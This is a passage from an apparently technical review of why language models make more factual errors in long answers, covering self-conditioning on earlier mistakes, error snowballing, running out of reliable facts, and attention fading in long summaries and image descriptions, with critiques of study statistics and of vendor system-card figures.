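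Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside an artificial task by reading annotated failures of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many actions. They estimated that self-conditioning or something like it played a part in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). Typically the agent repeated an action that had already failed. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from short descriptions which failures fitted.

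### Wrong drafts and newer models

Thinking protects less well when the earlier error concerns the very problem that the model is working on. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts, and then had them write their own solution. They used only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. On 13 such problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, the share of correct answers was:

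| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. The strongest models lost little, and GPT-5 did slightly better with one wrong draft than with none on problems from another competition. The instructions may explain why these results differ from those for the running sum. A model can ignore an old total, but it has to work through the faulty reasoning to check a draft.

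An early error makes later ones more likely partly because models imitate it. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues measured how similar two attempts were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. Accuracy on most tasks dropped even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, they got worse from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts got better.

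Repeated errors make the effect stronger. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro conversations in which the assistant had already answered the same problem incorrectly. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning and, after five wrong answers, by 36% on programming problems. Gemini lost accuracy even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. In three small open models, one wrong answer lowered average accuracy across six multiple-choice tests by 10 to 42%, depending on the model, and five wrong answers lowered it by 24 to 62%.

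Much of this was copying. After a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question had been repeated ten times, it accounted for at least 75% of the mistakes made by each of seven small models. The choices also became more uniform. Nam and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the answers varied over 50 attempts. Entropy is 2 if a model picks four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.86 to 0. Repeating an old error is less serious for a long answer than making new ones, because it adds no further falsehood. But an earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, for example in reply to "Is chess a game?", and found that this shifted the odds of "Yes" on the next, separate question.

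Models recover more often when the error is in the middle of their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) started from correct step-by-step solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 28% of cases. In 27% the model corrected the error, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning it. The test included only problems the model had already solved, which makes recovery easier, but it shows that a model can often still reach the right answer after a single planted error.

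Training can reduce the damage, though the results depend on the method. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on prompts that contained planted wrong answers. On such prompts, the trained models were 43% more accurate than models given ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not reliably get better at improving on their own failed attempts. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried a method that needs less compute, inserting artificial errors into reasoning and training models on examples of how to notice and correct them. This did not significantly improve results even on simple tasks, and models that caught a mistake often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the artificial errors and those that models make themselves, a mismatch that reinforcement learning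 on a model's own outputs avoids.

Errors also become harder to find once other statements are based on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, altered 346 figures in financial reports that passed through four AI agents in turn. In their example, an inflated cost figure for Boeing becomes a percentage increase and then a story about supply-chain trouble. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last. Checking the numbers against reference data after every stage left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end.

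### How often one false claim follows another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined how often false claims follow one another in ordinary long answers, which experiments with planted errors do not measure. It tested eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all running without thinking. The prompts were 64 biographies from FActScore, 401 topics from LongFact++, and 48 entries from WildHallucinations, a benchmark of things that real users had asked chatbots about. Claude split the answers into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported, using web search for the first two benchmarks and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

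For four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti compared claims that came directly after a supported claim with claims that came directly after an unsupported one. A model that knows nothing about a topic will produce long runs of false claims without any snowballing. To limit this problem, the main comparison includes only answers that contain both kinds of claim:

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
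|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Without the restriction, the ratios run from 1.28 to 2.85. Chakrabarti concludes that snowballing gets stronger as models grow. But from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the difference in error rates hardly changes, and the ratio rises because the larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model's ratio could not have been large, because with a base rate of 74% it cannot exceed 1.35. In a smaller test on 32 prompts with greedy decoding, the ratio was highest for the 4B model, at 2.14, and lower for the 8B and 14B models.

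The ratios also do not prove that the first false claim caused the second. Neighbouring claims in an answer tend to be about the same topic. If a model is reliable on a scientist's career but not on their childhood, it may make two false claims about the childhood in a row for that reason alone. Leaving out answers with only one kind of claim does not remove this problem.

### Are larger models less reliable?

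The paper's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable." This claim is based on how error rates change between the start and the end of an answer. On LongFact++, the relative increase is much larger for the larger Qwen3 models. The last column below applies that increase to the starting rate, and is approximate because the two published figures come from different statistical fits.

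| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative increase | Error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The 32B model is more accurate at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model is at the start. The 32B model's error rate rises by 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the 4B model. The larger models lose a greater share of their initial advantage, but they remain more accurate throughout on this benchmark.

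The paper's figure of a 39-fold growth in degradation comes from the biographies, where the error rate rose by 5.8% for the 1.7B model and by 229.6% for the 32B model. But the 1.7B model was already wrong 90.1% of the time at the start, so its error rate could not have risen by more than 11%. This ceiling accounts for most of the 39-fold difference.

Some of the data do count against the largest model, Qwen3-32B. By the same calculation, its error rate at the end of biographies is about 45%, compared with 36% for Qwen3-14B, and on WildHallucinations the rates are about 85% and 70%. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 64 and 48 prompts. They suggest that doubling a model's size does not always make the end of a long answer more accurate, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract. The error rate could also rise for reasons other than snowballing, such as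 a move to more obscure facts.

### Measuring disagreement with a larger model

Chakrabarti explains the trend by comparing each model M with a larger reference model O, usually from the same family. For every possible next token x, the comparison gives

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under M to its probability under O. It is positive when the token is more probable under M, negative when it is less probable under M, and zero when the two probabilities are equal.

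Suppose M gives the correct birth year and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each, while O gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.59 for the correct year and 1.61 for the wrong one. The mean of δ, weighted by M's probabilities, is 0.51. This mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The variance, 1.21, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the tokens. It is large here because M rates one year too low and the other much too high, by O's standard. The average of δ² splits exactly into two parts:

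average of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

In the example, 1.47 is the sum of two parts, 0.26 and 1.21, which Chakrabarti calls bias and risk respectively. Both shrink as Qwen3 models grow, but bias shrinks faster, so risk's share of the total rises from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

The model's own uncertainty, measured as entropy, cannot reveal this risk because it depends only on how evenly M spreads its probabilities. If M considers two years equally likely, its entropy is the same whether or not O agrees. Entropy and risk both jump at the start of the first unsupported claim in an answer. Entropy loses half of its jump in less than one token, while risk (measured as a standard deviation) takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. Chakrabarti interprets this as a state in which the model is confident but likely to err again. But a few tokens are only about the length of a phrase,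 and risk then settles near its earlier level. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.75 before the false claim and 0.82 afterwards. The reference model also makes mistakes, so disagreement with it does not always mean that M is wrong.

### Reducing the disagreement

To test whether risk causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran the reference model alongside the smaller one. When the reference strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated, the program altered the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens, starting at that point or just after it:

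q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the mean of δ before the change. The squared term makes tokens less probable the further their δ is from μ, and λ sets the strength of this effect. The program then chooses ν to keep the mean at μ. The resulting distribution of δ has a smaller variance.

Across six models from the three families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. It fell from 60.6% to 39.4% for OLMo 3 7B and from 45.7% to 11.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. The number of claims per answer changed by no more than 10%, so the drop was not due to the answers making fewer claims. Increasing the variance did not produce a similar drop in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so it is unlikely that just any random change to the text would have worked as well.

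The size of the effect is less certain. The answers were only 256 tokens long, there were only 20 to 23 of them for each Qwen3 and OLMo model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also requires a second, larger model at every token, and anyone who can run that model could have it write the answer instead, so the paper calls the result a ceiling rather than a practical method. Even with the mean of δ held fixed, the reference model's knowledge can still affect which tokens the program suppresses, so part of the improvement may come from that knowledge.

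A second version of the experiment tests snowballing more directly. Chakrabarti altered only the tokens between two consecutive false claims, which prevented 21 to 60% of the second false claims. But the answers had been selected because the second claim was false, and simply regenerating the text would have replaced some of those claims with true ones. Even right after a false claim, half of Qwen3-8B's next claims were supported. There was no control that redrew the text without reducing the variance, so this version cannot show how much of the gain came from lower risk.

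### Why follow-on errors are harder to flag

Semantic entropy is a common way to detect hallucinations without looking anything up. A program draws several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they disagree, on the assumption that a model gives answers that differ in meaning when it is guessing. In Chakrabarti's version, a second program judged whether each of 25 answers supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was high when these verdicts were mixed.

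For four Qwen3 models, the detector's score was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. The detector was therefore less likely to flag these follow-on claims, even though they outnumbered first false claims by 10,900 to 2,858. The ratio was highest in the smallest model, at six to one, and fell to 2.2 to one in the 8B model.

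Chakrabarti attributes the lower scores to the model's renewed confidence once it has committed to an error. The detector's design may also contribute, because the 25 answers were fresh replies to the prompt and did not continue from the false claim. If a model invents a prize and then a year for it, most of the other answers will not mention the prize or the year, and a claim that receives 25 verdicts of "neither" scores zero.

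## Running out of reliable facts

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of a little-known judge. A 100-word answer has room for the judge's nationality, date of birth and highest office, which appear in nearly every text about the person. A 500-word answer needs several times as many claims, so the model has to add schools, parents, early cases and honours that few of its training texts mention. Those later claims are more likely to be wrong even if no mistake leads to another. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to draw on less certain knowledge for a longer answer.

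A model that runs out of reliable facts can fill the space with irrelevant facts as well as invented ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) counts two kinds of unhelpful claims in biographies, those that are true but irrelevant and those that are relevant but unsupported. Every method that produced long answers sometimes produced many of both. A model trained with one of these methods, FactGRPO, was asked to write about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it wasn't sure it had any information and then drifted off the subject, but it still received a high factuality score.

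### How far precision falls

Zhao and colleagues had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o write about 183 people, some well known and some obscure, and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts for each subject differed only in the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and the model used greedy decoding. BAFE, which combines Wikipedia with Google Search, then checked every claim.

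Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The share of wrong claims therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in the biographies, an increase of 73%, and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects, an increase of 63%.

Most of the decline in accuracy comes early. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the error rate is 5.5% in the first 100 words of a biography, about 10% in the next 100, and about 11% on average in the 300 after that. This calculation is rough because GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch instead of extending the shorter ones. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o is unusually reliable on a few facts about each person and about equally likely to be wrong on any of the others.

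One published example fits the theory less well than it first appears to. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word biography, it dated the promotion to 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as false and treat as a speculative addition. But the date was not a new, more obscure fact, since GPT-4o had already given a different date for the same appointment in the shorter biography.

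### Testing three explanations

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three possible causes: one false statement leading to another (which they call error propagation), the growing length of the context, and running out of reliable facts (facts exhaustion).

To look for error propagation, they turned each biography into a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims. They then calculated its autocorrelation, which measures how closely the values in a series are related to values a fixed distance further on:

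rₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t, x̄ is the average for the whole answer, and k is the lag, or distance, between the two claims. If errors came in long runs, r would be well above zero at many lags. It was about 0.1 at a lag of one and close to zero at lags of two to eight. An unsupported claim therefore weakly predicted that the next one would be unsupported, but had almost no predictive value for later claims. As with Chakrabarti's ratios, the correlation between neighbouring claims may come from their shared topic.

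The formula subtracts each answer's own average, so it could miss an early mistake that made the entire rest of the answer less accurate. A second experiment covers that case. Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For Harrison Ford, they moved the date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. Factual precision was:

| Text checked | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
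|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The continuation was no less accurate after a false opening. The bottom row covers about 11,000 claims per column, so chance could easily produce a 0.4-point gap but would rarely hide a drop as large as the 4 points between short and long biographies. The continuations contained slightly fewer claims after a false opening, averaging 58.6 compared with 60.4 after the original one.

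To test the effect of a long context, the researchers asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in 200 words, and they scored only this section. Its precision was 92.50% after 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose slightly with length, from 92.49% to 92.79%. At these lengths, the amount of preceding text made no noticeable difference.

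The test of facts exhaustion kept each answer at 400 words and varied the number of topics. GPT-4o first wrote separate 400-word answers on a person's early life and career. It then wrote two answers covering both topics, with 200 words on each, in opposite orders. Each topic received 400 words in total either way, but GPT-4o had to go into depth only in the single-topic answers. Precision was 86.02% for single-topic answers and 88.27% for two-topic answers. When the topics were early life and personal life, it was 82.49% for single-topic answers and 85.35% for two-topic answers.

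Length cannot explain this gap, because all the answers were equally long. Facts exhaustion predicts this result, since 400 words about somebody's childhood require details that 200 words do not. But the evidence is indirect, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine GPT-4o's knowledge. A more direct test would be to question the model about each claim separately and check whether it is still less reliable on the facts that come late in its biographies.

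### Facts exhaustion and self-conditioning together

Zhao and colleagues describe an autocorrelation of 0.1 as weak, whereas Chakrabarti saw strong snowballing in Qwen3 models. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The autocorrelation at a lag of one is roughly the error rate after a wrong claim minus the error rate after a right one. If 9.5% of all claims are wrong, as in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means an error rate of about 18.6% after a wrong claim and 8.6% after a right one, which is a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 2.2. For Qwen3-8B, Chakrabarti's figures give a difference of 21 points and a ratio of 1.7. The effect is therefore weaker in GPT-4o than in Qwen3-8B when measured by the difference, but stronger when measured by the ratio.

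Neither measure shows whether errors pile up as an answer gets longer. Let eₜ be the chance that claim t is wrong, bₜ the chance that it is wrong when the claim before it was right, and c the added risk when the claim before it was wrong. Then

eₜ = bₜ + c × eₜ₋₁

If b stays constant, the error rate levels off at b/(1 − c) after a few claims. Self-conditioning raises the error rate by 11% when c is 0.1 and by 27% when c is 0.21. The rate keeps rising with length only if b itself rises, as it would if the model turned to less familiar facts. The two effects are therefore compatible. In this simple model, running out of reliable facts produces the decline in accuracy, and self-conditioning makes it somewhat steeper.

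The equation assumes that only the previous claim matters, which is not true of every task. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct output. One task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, swapping A with T and C with G. A model needs no knowledge beyond this rule, so it cannot run out of facts, yet average precision was 37.8%.

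Amit and colleagues kept the prompt the same, edited the letters a model had already written, and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right. Correcting errors helped, but by less. After they adjusted each measure for the other, the share of errors in the whole output so far had about twice the effect of the share among the last ten letters. Longer outputs were also less accurate when the share of earlier errors was the same. They estimated this effect statistically, without changing the length. Greater length lowered the chance of a correct letter by an estimated 0.43, but 95% of the drop occurred within the first 67 letters.

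Self-conditioning can therefore do serious damage in tasks where a model cannot run out of facts. Biographies may be unusually resistant to it, because a false date of birth, like the one given to Harrison Ford, conflicts with almost nothing in an actor's career. The planted error was also small, affecting about one in seven claims in a single sentence, whereas Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors across a model's entire history of answers.

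The long-context test provides better evidence because the errors were GPT-4o's own. At 400 words, answers about early life and personal life had a precision of 82.49%, or about one wrong claim in six. A longer first section would therefore have left more false statements in the context, on subjects closely related to the career section that followed, but the career section was just as accurate.

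Facts exhaustion better explains the decline in biographies of a few hundred words, but the evidence comes from a single model released in 2024. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because it follows length instructions well. They did not test reports of several thousand words, where small effects could accumulate further. The finding also does not carry over to proofs or code, where later steps use the results of earlier ones.

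### When length is a symptom

Outside controlled experiments, a long answer may be wrong for reasons unrelated to its length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers to short factual questions from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time for Llama and 69% for Mistral, where 50% would mean no connection. The paper suggests that models add explanation to keep a false answer coherent, and that early errors snowball.

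One simpler explanation is that a hard question may cause both the mistake and the extra words. Another is that the study counted refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is longer than a one-word answer. Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems by requesting outputs of every length about the same subjects and measuring the share of wrong claims.

Asking for a longer answer can also change what the model writes about. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) gave three models prompts from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for detailed information on a subject. They compared the original prompts with versions that asked for about 180 words on three numbered aspects or about 750 words on ten. The table shows the share of answers they counted as hallucinated. The last column is calculated from the counts they report.

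| Model | Original prompt | 180 words, three aspects | 750 words, ten aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, barely changed. For the other two, the longest answers seem to be the most accurate, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. But these figures are not evidence against a fall in factual precision, because Fujikawa and Sato did not count claims. Instead, GPT-5 mini gave each whole answer a single verdict without looking anything up. An answer four times as long has more opportunities for a mistake, so the falling rate suggests that GPT-5 mini was judging whether an answer was broadly correct and passing over isolated errors. Its verdicts on short answers from another benchmark agreed with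 human labels 95.3% of the time, but Fujikawa and Sato warn that this does not establish its accuracy on LongFact.

The wording of the prompts may still matter. A prompt for three aspects in 180 words allows 60 words for each, and a prompt for ten aspects in 750 words allows 75. The longer answers therefore cover more aspects at nearly the same depth, like the two-topic biographies in which GPT-4o made fewer errors. If facts exhaustion is the main problem, asking for more topics should reduce a long answer's accuracy less than asking for more detail on one topic.

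Correcting for length can reverse a comparison between two styles of answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested systems that retrieve documents before they answer, using 50 concise answers and 50 wordy ones. The concise answers at first seemed more faithful to the documents, but the wordy answers scored higher after a statistical correction for length.

### Figures for current models

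OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models without web access. Their error rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact questions about concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore biographies. Every model did worse on the biographies, as GPT-4o did in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also from 2025, reports the number of correct claims per response, which gives some indication of length. The gpt-5-thinking model got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, and averaged 7.2 correct claims to o3's 7.7. Counting both correct and wrong claims, its responses contained roughly 15% fewer claims than o3's. If length affects the error rate about as much as it does in GPT-4o, a difference that small could explain very little of the improvement.

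OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. *GPT 5.5*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the finding that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. This presumably means 23% fewer wrong claims, since claims that are already more than 81% accurate cannot become 23% more likely to be right. Another newsletter, by karozieminski, reports that responses were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. If errors were rare and independent, 26% more claims per answer would produce this pattern.

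OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. It reports significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, but gives no error rate per claim. It reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

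Neither card describes a length adjustment for these results, although both describe one for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. HealthBench gives points for each checklist item an answer covers, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI measured this effect by running several models at different levels of wordiness. It now deducts between 0.20 and 3.92 points, depending on the version of the test, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.1 Instant beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 23.0 to 21.3 before the adjustment and lost by 21.6 to 22.9 after it.

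*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max also scored higher when the prompt asked for detailed answers, which were three to four times as long as the concise ones. Like F1@K, such scores can rise while factual precision falls.

Astra's lower error rate in the hallucination test is probably not due to brevity, since its HealthBench answers were about as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,760 and 1,764 characters on average). This is weak evidence, because the two tests used different prompts. Two Stanford researchers also told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. To separate accuracy from length, OpenAI would have to request the same number of words from both models and publish the error rate per claim at each length.

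## Losing track of the source and the instructions

Unsupported statements can become more common towards the end of a long summary, even though a model with a source document should be less likely to run out of reliable facts than one writing from memory. One proposed reason is that the source loses influence as the model's own text builds up. Instructions could lose influence in the same way. For example, a model told to put a gym on the 34th floor of a building may write thousands of words before it reaches that floor.

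### A shrinking share of the context

A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, giving each earlier token a weight. Softmax, which also produces the next-token probabilities, turns relevance scores into these weights, so they add up to one over the prompt and everything written so far. Each new token takes a share, so a prompt token's weight falls if its score stays the same. If all scores are equal, a 1,000-token prompt receives 91% of the attention after 100 tokens of output and 20% after 4,000. In practice, scores differ. If each prompt token scored 3 points higher than each output token, the prompt would still receive 83% after 4,000.

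Attention can therefore fade but does not always, and fading does not necessarily cause errors. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues tested, a longer first section did not make the next one less accurate, although those prompts contained no source to lose track of. To test whether fading attention causes errors, researchers could change only the attention weights and check whether the number of errors changes.

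### Where errors fall in a summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The target length for short summaries was 100 to 200 words. For long summaries, it was 200 to 250 words for the shortest texts and 1,600 to 2,000 for the longest. The researchers split the summaries into atomic facts and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the best-matching source sentence supported each fact. They then divided each summary into five equal parts. The table shows their scores averaged over the eight source lengths.

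| Model | Short summary, first four fifths | Short summary, last fifth | Long summary, first four fifths | Long summary, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

(One table in the paper prints GPT-4o mini's scores under Llama's name. The figures here come from the appendix, which lists the two models separately.)

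The last fifth scored lowest for most models, and the length of the source made little difference to the drop. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the drop is larger in long summaries, but these averages support that for only two of the four models. The gap between the last fifth and the rest grew from 6.6 to 8.3 points for Llama and from 5.3 to 7.2 for Qwen. It shrank from 9.7 to 8.4 for GPT-4o mini, whose long summaries were less faithful throughout, and from 4.8 to 0.7 for Mistral.

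The scoring method may exaggerate the drop. It compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several points from the source can get a low score. Yang and colleagues checked this by scoring human-written news summaries the same way. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. But those human summaries are lists of highlights, which rarely end with a general conclusion, so the comparison does not rule out this problem.

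To test the attention explanation, Yang and colleagues divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the attention weights between these blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the average weight was nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the other two. In Mistral, which had almost no late drop in long summaries, all three were similar. They conclude that attention to the model's own text is associated with hallucination. This is a correlation, and the clearest contrast is between two models that also differ in their training. A closing sentence also naturally draws on the text before it, whether or not it is accurate.

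### What reduced the late errors

Yang and colleagues then tried four remedies on sources of 7,000 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline:

| Method | First four fifths | Last fifth | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore: summarise 2,048-token chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| LongWriter: a version of Llama trained on long outputs | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
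| MInference: attention restricted to selected tokens | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| AdaCAD: decoding that favours the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Summarising in chunks worked best, which fits both explanations. Chunking gives the model less text to handle at once, which would help if attention were the problem. It also makes the model draw on every part of the source, which would help if the model were running out of material.

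AdaCAD is a more direct test of whether the source loses influence. It compares the next-token probabilities with and without the source and favours tokens that the source makes more likely. If the source's fading influence caused the late errors, AdaCAD should have helped most at the end, but it improved the first four fifths and left the last fifth at 0.64, so the drop widened. This may be because a nearly finished summary already contains much of the source, so removing the source changes the probabilities less. MInference alters attention to process long inputs faster, not specifically to direct attention back to the source, so its smaller drop is weak evidence for the attention explanation.

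### Length or a lack of material

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found no general tendency for models to hallucinate more on longer sources, as would be expected if a long context were harmful in itself. Human annotators checked 660 summaries, which ten models had written from 66 passages. Some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, often because they added information that the passage did not contain. However, most passages in the underlying dataset had fewer than 400 words, and the benchmark includes only summaries that were hard for automatic detectors to judge. The finding also concerns the length of the source, so it provides little evidence about errors late in a long output.

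Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, tend to mention nonexistent objects late in their descriptions of pictures. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested more directly whether length causes these late errors. They argue that the model runs out of objects it can recognise but keeps writing to make the description seem complete. They tested this on 500 photographs with three older models, LLaVA v1.5, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4. For each invented object, they recorded its relative position, which is its place in the answer divided by the answer's length.

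In one test, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area, leaving fewer objects to describe. In the other, they kept the whole photograph but added two sentences describing it to the prompt, then asked for other details, so the model had to avoid objects already mentioned. In both tests, invented objects appeared earlier in the answer, and adding more descriptive sentences moved them earlier still.

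The cropping test is more convincing than the test that adds sentences to the prompt. Adding sentences puts more text between the image and the answer, so a model that loses track of the image as text accumulates could produce the same result. Cropping adds no text, but it cuts through objects at the edges, which may make them harder to recognise. An earlier relative position also does not necessarily mean more errors. Still, the result resembles facts exhaustion, because the model starts hallucinating sooner when it has less information to use.

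Across five different prompts about each photograph, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one answer, and the rest recurred in at least two. This also suggests that the objects don't come mainly from random mistakes building up in each answer, because then they should vary more.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether attention could identify the invented objects. They used AUROC, a measure on which 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from invented objects. The share of attention on the image scored between 44.9 and 64.3, depending on the model, so it is a poor guide to errors, at least in these models. An object's position in the answer scored higher, at 70.5 to 71.1. The pattern of attention was more informative. When a model named a real object, its attention usually focused on the relevant part of the image, while attention for the invented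 objects in the same answer tended to be scattered in a similar pattern. A detector based on this similarity scored 76.2 to 82.3.

Newer vision-language models also make more errors in longer answers, but the type of question explains much of the connection. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 chest X-rays. They counted missed findings as hallucinations. Answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and answers without one averaged 402. But the short answers mostly came from yes/no questions, and many of the long ones came from requests for possible diagnoses, which invite speculation. GPT-5.1 made errors in 29.8% of its yes/no answers and 96.5% of its diagnostic answers. In open-ended reports, GPT-5.1 wrote more than Gemini 3 Flash (2,084 characters compared with 1,229), but a smaller share of its reports contained errors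 (86.9% compared with 95.7%).

### Broken instructions and unwritten sections

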